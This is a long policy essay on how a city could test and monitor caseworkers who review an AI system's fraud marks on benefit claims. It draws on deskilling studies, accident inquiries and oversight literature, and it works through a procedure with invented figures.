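After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no measurable change in either group's unaided performance. However, the interval for the experienced doctors includes a drop of about five points, nearly as large as the drop in the earlier Polish study, so the trial neither confirms nor refutes that study's finding.

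Both results could be correct. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. The Norwegian trial also excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm. If AI makes doctors less careful mainly about small polyps, the effect would appear in the Polish results but not in the Norwegian ones.

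*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline in unaided detection over three years at a Japanese hospital with AI in half of its examination rooms. But doctors can improve over three years for many reasons, which could hide a loss caused by AI. Even after the researchers matched patients in the two groups, doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and 16 in the group with it. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the researchers attribute this mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients. They also conclude that the studies of skill loss differ too much in period, population and method to give a definite answer.

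The city can't tell from these studies how much skill its caseworkers will lose. It could measure the loss during ordinary work by hiding the mark on a small random share of claims, much as van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals separately track performance with and without AI.

### What a decision log can measure

The office could start a log without a research team. For each claim, its system could record the mark, the software version, the caseworker, the documents she opened, the time she took and her decision.

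An override rate is ambiguous on its own, but a manager can investigate a sudden change in it by checking what else changed at the time. Suppose caseworkers reject 9% of marks in May and 4% in June. If the supplier updated the software on 1 June, its marks may have become more accurate. If the office raised its daily target that day, caseworkers may have stopped reading.

Time per case reveals poor checking more reliably than it confirms good checking. Nobody can read a four-page file in nine seconds, so a caseworker who pays a claim that quickly is relying on the mark. If the file was open for forty minutes, she may have studied it or been away from her desk. A record of which documents she opened helps a little more. It would show whether she opened the employer's letter on page four, but not what she made of it.

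Logs can also show how much caseworkers disagree, provided the office assigns claims at random rather than giving the difficult ones to senior staff, so that everyone gets a similar mix. At their earlier rates, Nora rejects 3.8% of marks and Ines 21.5%, so if both decided the same 1,000 claims, they would disagree on at least 177. Only one of the two possible decisions on each claim is right, so they must make at least 177 mistakes between them. The office can work this out without knowing the right decision on any claim, but it can't work out who made the mistakes.

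### Claims that never reveal the right answer

If the office pays a claim, it often learns later whether the mark was right, because next year's tax records may show that the family earned more than it declared. But suppose that when a caseworker holds a claim, the office asks for more papers and rejects the claim if they don't arrive in time. A dishonest claimant might not send them, but an honest mother might also miss the deadline because her employer never answers her emails. The office closes both files and gets no later evidence of which claim was sound.

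Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The decision determines which outcomes anyone sees, and this can make a poor caseworker look good. The table uses the same three caseworkers and the same software as before, which marks 200 of 1,000 claims suspect (60 of them wrongly) and 800 sound (40 of them wrongly). It assumes that each caseworker's acceptance and detection rates are the same for both marks, and that the office rejects every claim she holds.

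| | Claims paid | Paid claims that turn out to be unsound | Sound claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 792 | 35 (4.4%) | 63 |
| Ines | 723 | 29 (4.0%) | 126 |
| Vera | 793 | 20 (2.5%) | 47 |

The office sees only the first two columns, in which Ines does slightly better than Nora. The third column shows that Ines turns away twice as many families who were entitled to the money as Nora does. A caseworker who rejected every claim she doubted even slightly would look even better to the office.

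Appeals show whether some rejections were correct, but the appealed cases aren't a representative sample. People are more likely to appeal if they have time, speak the language well or know someone who can help. If a caseworker's rejections are rarely overturned on appeal, she may be deciding well, or the people she wrongly rejects may not be appealing.

The field studies had the same problem. In Allegheny County, nobody visited the families whose reports the screeners set aside, so the figures on services cover only the reports they chose to investigate. In Virginia, it is hard to tell whether a person in prison would have stayed out of trouble if he had been free. A doctor who misses an adenoma doesn't know it was there, so a detection rate is informative only if the patients in both periods had about as many adenomas to find. The changes in patients therefore matter a great deal in interpreting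 the Polish result.

### Reviewing a random sample blind

The most direct remedy is to have a senior officer decide a sample of claims again. The office would draw the sample at random from all decided claims, including rejected ones. The officer would have enough time to read each file properly and would not see the software's mark or the first caseworker's decision.

The sample has to be random because managers tend to review cases that already look odd, and reviewing those doesn't show how often ordinary cases go wrong. The review has to be blind because the second officer might otherwise defer to the mark, or to a colleague she doesn't want to embarrass.

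A modest sample would be enough to correct the impression that Ines is more accurate than Nora. If the office reviewed 100 of the claims that Ines rejected, it should expect about 45 to be sound (95% interval roughly 36% to 55%). Among 100 of Vera's rejections, it should expect about 23 (16% to 32%). The office would have to sample paid claims separately to find wrongful payments. It could then estimate each caseworker's overall accuracy by weighting the two results by the number of claims the caseworker rejected and paid.

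The second officer also makes mistakes. Suppose she is right on 95% of claims and her mistakes are independent of Vera's, who is wrong on 6.7%. They will disagree on about 11% of claims, and the second officer will be wrong in more than two fifths of those disagreements. The office should therefore send disagreements to a third person before counting them against anyone. If both officers miss the same thing, such as an out-of-date tax record, they will agree on the wrong answer and no third person will see the claim. The office could catch some of these cases by phoning the employer or the claimant in a smaller sample of claims to collect evidence that was never in the file.

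Two other methods need no second reader. If the law allows, the office could pay a small random share of the claims it would otherwise reject and see how many turn out to be unsound. This risks money but doesn't delay anyone's rent. If the software produces a score and marks claims above a cut-off as suspect, the office could also compare claims just above and just below the cut-off, as Stevenson and Doleac did. This would show how strongly the word "suspect" influences caseworkers, but not whether they were right to be influenced by it.

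### What accident inquiries add

Inquiries can establish details that no log contains, such as what an operator believed, what her training had left out and which equipment hadn't arrived. But they examine failures and not the cases where a crew correctly held its fire or a test driver braked in time, so they can't show how often operators fail or whether a better-trained operator would have done better. Investigators also know how the case ended, which makes warning signs look more obvious than they were.

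During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy Hornet, killing all three airmen. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an enemy missile that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

The crew lacked practice in recognising false alarms. They had completed their training, so a training record would have shown nothing wrong, but the training focused on generic threats and taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The army had also sent the battery into action before its communications equipment arrived, so the crew could reach headquarters only through another unit. They didn't have all the codes for identifying friendly aircraft, the system's definition of a hostile missile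 was too broad, and the Tornado's own identification signal had probably failed.

The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war as a whole. Its 2005 summary describes the system's operation as largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Iraq launched nine ballistic missile attacks. Crews therefore needed strong evidence before they fired, yet their training had prepared them for many missiles and few friendly aircraft.

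In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone, according to investigators. She looked up about a second before the impact. The EDPS uses the case to illustrate the mistaken assumption that a human supervisor will be ready to take over.

The Uber driver apparently lacked attention more than skill. In a driving test, she could probably have shown that she could see a pedestrian and brake, and she would have passed a quiz on the company's phone ban. In its 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board named her distraction as the main cause, and prosecutors charged only her. But the board also found that Uber had done too little about people's tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. Months earlier, the company had cut the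 crew of each car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the drivers, but managers rarely looked at the footage.

The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off the manufacturer's automatic braking while its own system was driving. The inquiry shows that a one-off test of ability would have missed the main risk, which was what a driver does after many uneventful hours. We can't tell from it how many attentive drivers would have prevented the crash.

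In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police advised a safety committee in Birmingham on whether supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should be allowed to attend a match at Aston Villa. The committee decided to keep them out. The police report included a past match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. The chief constable told a parliamentary committee that officers had found it through a Google search, but in January 2026 he corrected himself and said it had come from the chatbot Microsoft Copilot.

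Whoever used Copilot failed to check its answer against a list of fixtures, which would have taken a minute or two and required no knowledge of AI. That person may not have known that a chatbot can invent a football match, or may have known and not bothered to check. Training might help in the first case, but in the second the force would need a rule requiring someone to confirm each claim before it goes into a report.

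Nobody caught the error before the force's report reached the committee, and the force's leaders took until January to establish where the claim had come from. Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed the case for the Home Secretary that month and found that the force had shown confirmation bias by looking for evidence to support the decision it wanted. The force had also overstated the threat from Maccabi supporters in ways unrelated to Copilot. An officer who checked the fixture would have removed one false statement from the report, but the committee might well have reached the same decision.

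## How an impact assessment could test operators before and after deployment

An impact assessment could require evidence of the caseworkers' competence while the city can still change the software, the screen or the job. An inquiry identifies what a reviewer missed only after someone has been harmed. Several authors want impact assessments to require this evidence, but they disagree about how much proof a deployer should need.

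### Standards for the reviewer

Levitina treats the software and the person who reviews it as two parts of one decision process. A deployer has to answer for the result, so in her view it should examine both.

She wants data protection and fundamental rights impact assessments to include criteria for overseers' competence, knowledge and moral character, a detailed job description, and periodic reviews of how well overseers apply what they know. An auditor should be able to trace what the human contributed to a decision, and overseers should be able to explain why they overrode the AI. She also suggests getting second opinions, for instance from the data protection officer, and protecting staff who report failures from retaliation.

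This would fill much of the gap in Article 27. But Levitina makes a legal argument and doesn't specify a test or a passing score. The city could satisfy most of her list with a yearly appraisal in which Nora tells her manager that she checks the files.

### From a checklist to an experiment

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* compares two ways of checking whether oversight works. One is a checklist, which an auditor uses to confirm that the overseer is adequately trained, knows about the tendency to trust AI too much, and has a stop button. This is quick and cheap, but Nora, who catches one wrong mark in five, could satisfy every item.

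In an experiment, staff oversee the system for a set time while evaluators record whether they notice bad outputs, step in when they should, and correct the errors accurately. Evaluators could also compare several screens or work arrangements. Experiments provide empirical evidence, but they require people trained in psychology or user research, and the results may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear whether every software update or change of staff requires a new experiment.

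The paper suggests combining the two by running an experiment when the checklist doesn't give a clear result. But a deployer who fills in its own checklist will usually find the result clear, and the paper warns that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. It would be safer to base the decision to run an experiment on the possible harm to claimants.

*READY or Not* (2026), which is about AI agents in companies, offers a useful rule for deployers that fall in between. They should either measure how often human review succeeds or openly state the success rate they assume. If the city wrote "we assume that caseworkers reject 60% of wrong marks", a councillor could ask why, which she couldn't do if the city had only ticked a box.

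### Proof before adoption

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. None required anyone to evaluate people and the algorithm together before deployment.

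He finds two flaws in these policies. First, most research suggests people can't reliably do the oversight asked of them. Police in London, for example, judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. The second flaw follows from the first, because a safeguard that doesn't work makes a flawed system look safe enough to buy and shifts blame from the leaders who bought it to the staff who use it.

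Green therefore wants to reverse the burden of proof. A government agency should assume that human oversight will fail until it has evidence to the contrary. It would first have to justify using the algorithm at all. Some uses should be banned, and the case for the others gets weaker the more discretion a decision needs and the less trustworthy the algorithm is. It would then need evidence from laboratory experiments, first with members of the public, which find problems quickly, and then with practitioners. The agency would publish a report, including its monitoring plan, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. One of his models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

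Levitina would raise the standard for overseers, while Green would require the city to prove that its oversight works and to stop using the software if it can't.

### Whether people can learn the task

Green bases his pessimism on experiments and on how agencies use algorithms. They adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, which he considers harder than making the prediction. He says training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it. The physicians who followed wrong advice after 20 hours of AI training fit this view.

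The best reply is that a reviewer only has to be right on enough of the claims the software gets wrong, not better than it overall. On those claims she may have information the software lacks, as the call screeners in Allegheny County did because they had heard the call. Averages also hide people like Vera and the specialist examiners at the Australian passport office. Green himself says that how good oversight could get is an open question, and he lists methods worth studying, such as having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's.

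Training can help caseworkers catch an error only if something in the file reveals it. For example, if the employer's letter on page four shows that a mark is wrong, the office can teach caseworkers to look for such evidence.

Whatever the tests show, Green is right that skilled reviewers can't fix a system whose purpose violates people's rights, and that their skill may make the system harder to oppose. The city therefore has to decide whether the system's purpose violates people's rights before it tests any reviewers.

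### Judging character or judging conduct

Levitina wants overseers to have moral qualities such as integrity, prudence, impartiality and benevolence. She has a point, because a skills test would not have identified the Robodebt employees who approved debt notices without checking them.

But an office would probably struggle to grade benevolence fairly. Managers tend to favour people who resemble them. Caseworkers whose jobs depend on a questionnaire will give the answers that keep them employed, and questions about values can stray into religion or politics. Bad conduct may also have little to do with character. The Polish advisers whose managers prohibited overrides would have looked passive however honest they were.

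The city could assess conduct instead. It could test impartiality by varying only the claimant's name and comparing the whole team's results. It could measure willingness to act by asking caseworkers during a test how sure they are that a mark is wrong, then checking whether they rejected it.

Ethical reasoning is harder to score. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, divide it into four skills: spotting an ethical problem, working out which requirement it touches, choosing a measure to address it, and weighing requirements that conflict. People practise these in small groups on realistic cases. In early pilots, participants had trouble working out which requirement a problem touched, although this had looked easy. The programme is for engineers, researchers and ethics reviewers, and its dilemmas have no single correct answer, so it doesn't provide a pass mark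 for caseworkers. But an office could use the format for training, perhaps with a case in which a claimant is missing a document and faces eviction the next day.

### When a test makes blame easier to assign

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people take the blame for failures of automated systems over which they had limited control. The term is based on the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

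One of her cases is the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. The operators made the meltdown worse by shutting off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generators, so the operators inferred it from a reading that was misleading that night. Managers had also kept the plant running for weeks with a pipe that kept clogging.

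Testing caseworkers could make this kind of blame easier. Suppose Vera passes a test in March, then accepts a wrong mark in October, and a family loses its home. The city can say it checked her competence, so the fault must be hers. If she had failed the test, the city could call her a known weak reviewer.

This is a serious objection to individual certificates, but Elish's own analysis gives a reason to test people and software together. Regulators certify an autopilot as software. It counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, even though people are bad at taking over suddenly. No certificate covers the interaction between pilot and software, so when an accident starts there, only the pilot appears to have failed. A joint test covers that interaction. If the city runs one before launch, a poor result counts against its plan.

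An impact assessment can also protect a caseworker later. Green would not excuse operators entirely, but he would hold them less accountable if the agency should never have used the algorithm or if nobody could reasonably have done the oversight. Suppose the city's test showed that its caseworkers catch 55% of wrong "suspect" marks at their normal workload. If the city went ahead, it would do so knowing that they would miss about 45%.

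For this to work, the city has to record the test conditions, including workload, and treat the result as evidence about those conditions. The EDPS checklist recommends that, after a failure, institutions look for the underlying cause instead of a scapegoat. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that overriding the system should not harm people's careers, even where an office measures how many cases they complete. Otherwise the city would penalise caseworkers for using the skill it tests.

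### Deployers with two reviewers

The test described below would take the city about 67 working days of staff time. A housing charity with two caseworkers can't spare that much time, and testing only two people wouldn't produce a reliable result anyway. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that uncertainty about compliance could hold back the use of AI, especially in small businesses.

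Small deployers could pool resources. Twenty charities that use the same product could share one set of test claims and one evaluator, or the supplier could publish results from its customers' staff. But these results would be less useful to a charity the more its working conditions differed from those of the test. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most empirical research on oversight consists of controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks, and researchers are only beginning to observe how people oversee AI at work. A charity using shared results would have to compare the software version, the kinds of claims and the workload with its own.

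The charity could then state the detection rate it is assuming and have the second caseworker check every decision that goes against a claimant. It could also use free guidance, such as the guidelines on meaningful human intervention that the Dutch Data Protection Authority has developed, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). If the charity can't do even this much, it shouldn't use the software for decisions that could make people lose their homes, because a wrong decision hurts a family just as much when a small organisation makes it.

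The objection that testing costs too much is stronger for AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that thorough testing of agents that take many steps is too expensive for most deployers, and that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. If the city replaced its software with an agent, it would probably have to limit what the agent is allowed to do, because it couldn't afford to test everything the agent might do.

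### A procedure for the benefits office

None of these works sets out a complete procedure with thresholds. The procedure below combines their proposals with steps constructed for the invented benefits office, and the last column of the table shows where each step comes from. All the figures for the city are invented.

| Step | Evidence | Who runs it | What the city publishes | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
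| 1. Justify using the software | purpose, legal basis, system test | benefits department; council approves | the justification | Green |
| 2. Define the role and the errors that matter | job description, workload, past errors | managers, caseworkers, claimants' groups | role, powers and workload | Levitina; Gaube and colleagues; separate errors for each mark constructed |
| 3. Set minimum rates | harm done by each kind of mistake | council | weights and minimums | constructed |
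| 4. Test staff with and without the marks | old claims with known answers | outside evaluator | results for the team | tests of practitioners from Green, unaided tests from EDPS; design constructed |
| 5. Deploy, redesign or stop | test results and minimums | council, advised by the evaluator | the decision and its reasons | evidence before adoption from Green; decision rule constructed |
| 6. Monitor | logs, blind reviews, planted errors, complaints | internal audit, with periodic outside audits | team results every quarter | EDPS; *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*; sample sizes constructed |
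| 7. Retest | software versions, staff changes, monitoring results | outside evaluator | new results for the team | review after updates from EDPS; other triggers constructed |

The department that wants the software should not grade the test. The data protection officer can advise on the plan and comment on the results, but would lose her independence if she ran the programme.

### What the city needs from its reviewers

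The city first has to say what it wants human review to achieve. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding aims: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and making better decisions with the system than either the person or the system could alone. If the city tells claimants that a caseworker protects them from wrong marks, it has promised at least that caseworkers will detect the system's errors.

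The city also has to choose the reviewers. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that the role usually goes either to experts in the subject or to people trained to detect AI failures. Rent claims depend on benefit rules, so the city picks caseworkers. It writes down how many claims each caseworker will decide in a day and whether they can pay a claim marked suspect without asking anyone. Writing this down can expose problems early. When Gaube and colleagues documented a hiring system this way, they found a risk that each of the two official overseers would leave the oversight to the other.

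The minimum rates depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the council decides that one wrongful hold does as much harm as three wrongful payments, so it scores each wrongful hold as three points and each wrongful payment as one. In 1,000 claims, the software wrongly marks 60 as suspect and 40 as sound, as before. The wrong "suspect" marks add up to 180 points of harm, and the wrong "sound" marks add up to 40.

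The council wants review to remove at least a third of the 180 points of harm from wrong "suspect" marks, or 60 points. The software also marks 140 claims suspect correctly. If caseworkers accept 90% of these marks, they wrongly pay the other 14 claims, which adds 14 points of harm. So they must remove 74 of the 180 points, which takes a detection rate of just over 41%. The city rounds this up to 42%.

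Under these weights, rejecting a wrong "sound" mark saves one point, while rejecting a right one loses three. Of these marks, 760 are right and 40 are wrong. Caseworkers who rejected all 40 wrong marks would still do more harm than good if they also rejected more than 13 right ones. They therefore need to accept more than 98% of the right marks, and a higher share if they miss any errors.

### Running the test

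The city already has 1,000 old claims with known answers from the system test. It divides 500 of them into five sets of 100, each with the software's real marks and the usual share of errors. An outside evaluator draws 20 of the 40 caseworkers at random, because volunteers might be unusually good. Each of the 20 decides one set with the marks and another without, and half start with the marks. No caseworker gets a claim she originally decided.

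The caseworkers work at their own desks at the normal rate of 60 claims a day, so 200 claims take each of them a little over three days. Before this test, the supplier or a university could try out the screen on members of the public, as Green suggests. That could reveal a confusing button, but not how caseworkers will judge a claim, because members of the public don't know the rent rules.

Suppose the 2,000 decisions in each condition produce these results:

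| | Wrongful holds | Wrongful payments | Points of harm | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers alone | 130 | 150 | 540 | 86.0% |
| Software alone | 120 | 80 | 440 | 90.0% |
| Caseworkers review every mark | 92 | 92 | 368 | 90.8% |
| Caseworkers review only "suspect" marks (calculated) | 54 | 108 | 270 | 91.9% |

With the software's marks, caseworkers were more accurate than they were alone and slightly more accurate than the software. A city that looked only at accuracy would probably go ahead, but the separate rates show a problem with how caseworkers reviewed "sound" marks. They rejected 66 of the 120 wrong "suspect" marks, a detection rate of 55%, and accepted 90% of the right ones, so they met the minimum. But they caught only 16 of the 80 wrong "sound" marks and rejected 38 of the 1,520 right ones. Accepting 97.5% of the right "sound" marks was too low a rate for their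 review to do any good, even if they had caught every error. Their review of "sound" marks added 98 points of harm.

### Deploy, redesign or stop

The city should redesign the process. It could pay claims marked sound automatically, if its lawyers confirm that the law allows this, and have caseworkers review only those marked suspect. Or it could still have a caseworker review every claim, but require a second caseworker to agree before anyone holds a claim marked sound. The EDPS checklist recommends that more than one person independently review decisions with serious effects.

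Either way, the city has to test the new arrangement. The last row of the table is a calculation that assumes caseworkers would treat "suspect" marks the same way if they saw no other marks. They might not, because three in ten "suspect" marks are wrong, compared with one in ten of all marks. The city should run the retest on the 500 old claims it hasn't yet used in a test.

The detection rate is also less certain than it looks, because the 120 decisions on wrong "suspect" marks involved only 30 different claims. If the caseworkers who saw the same claim nearly always agreed, the 95% interval would run from about 38% to 71%, and the lower end is below the minimum. So even after a good retest, the city should begin in one district and have a second person read every claim that a caseworker holds.

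The council should decide in advance when to abandon the software. One reasonable rule is to do so if people using it do more harm than caseworkers working alone, or if the team still misses the minimum after one redesign. Without such a rule, the city could keep adjusting and retesting until the team passed by luck.

### After the launch

The EDPS gives the example of sampling 10% of decision logs. The city decides 2,400 claims a day, so deciding 240 of them again would take four full-time caseworkers. A program can scan the full 10% for implausibly quick decisions, and senior officers can review a much smaller sample blind.

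A sample of fifty "suspect" claims a week would include about 195 wrong marks in a quarter, enough to estimate the team's detection rate to within about seven percentage points. The sample must include claims where the caseworker accepted the mark, because *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing agreements as well as overrides to find rubber-stamping. A smaller sample of claims marked "sound" would show whether the software's errors are changing. Green also wants agencies to check overrides for racial disparities, which the city can do for the groups it has lawful data on.

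The city should retest caseworkers when the supplier changes the data source, when the quarterly detection rate falls below the minimum, or when enough staff have left. If a fifth of the caseworkers leave every year, and tested and newer staff are equally likely to leave, only about half of the tested team will remain after three years. New caseworkers could take the test during training, and the city could retest the whole team when 25% of its members have been replaced.

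*READY or Not* proposes that deployers report how reliable the human and the AI are together, how much work the oversight takes, and what it costs. The city can publish these figures for each software version, along with its minimums and the number of claims behind each rate. Levitina wants deployers to tell people how much a human took part in the decision about them. The city could therefore tell a claimant in a letter that caseworkers correct about half of the wrong "suspect" marks in tests, which might encourage her to appeal. The city should keep the test claims secret, and should not publish results for groups of fewer than ten caseworkers, because colleagues could work out who did badly.

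### Protecting the people who take the test

Test results are personal data about employees, so the testing programme may need its own data protection impact assessment. The EDPS wants operators to be able to stop a system without fear of reprisal, and Levitina wants protection for whistle-blowers. The other safeguards in this section are this report's own suggestions.

The city should agree on the rules with staff representatives before the first test. The evaluator stores names separately from results and gives managers figures for the team. Each caseworker sees her own result with its margin of error and can challenge an answer she thinks is wrong. A caseworker who uses a screen reader gets the same equipment and time as in her normal work. The evaluator deletes individual results after the next test, and the city doesn't use them to decide pay, promotion or dismissal.

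Claimants could fairly object that these rules might protect a caseworker who misses almost every wrong mark. One short test can't reliably identify her, so the evaluator would first offer practice and a longer test. If the longer test confirms the result, a colleague countersigns her decisions, or she moves to work that doesn't involve marks, at the same pay. Her manager learns that she needs a countersignature but doesn't see her score.
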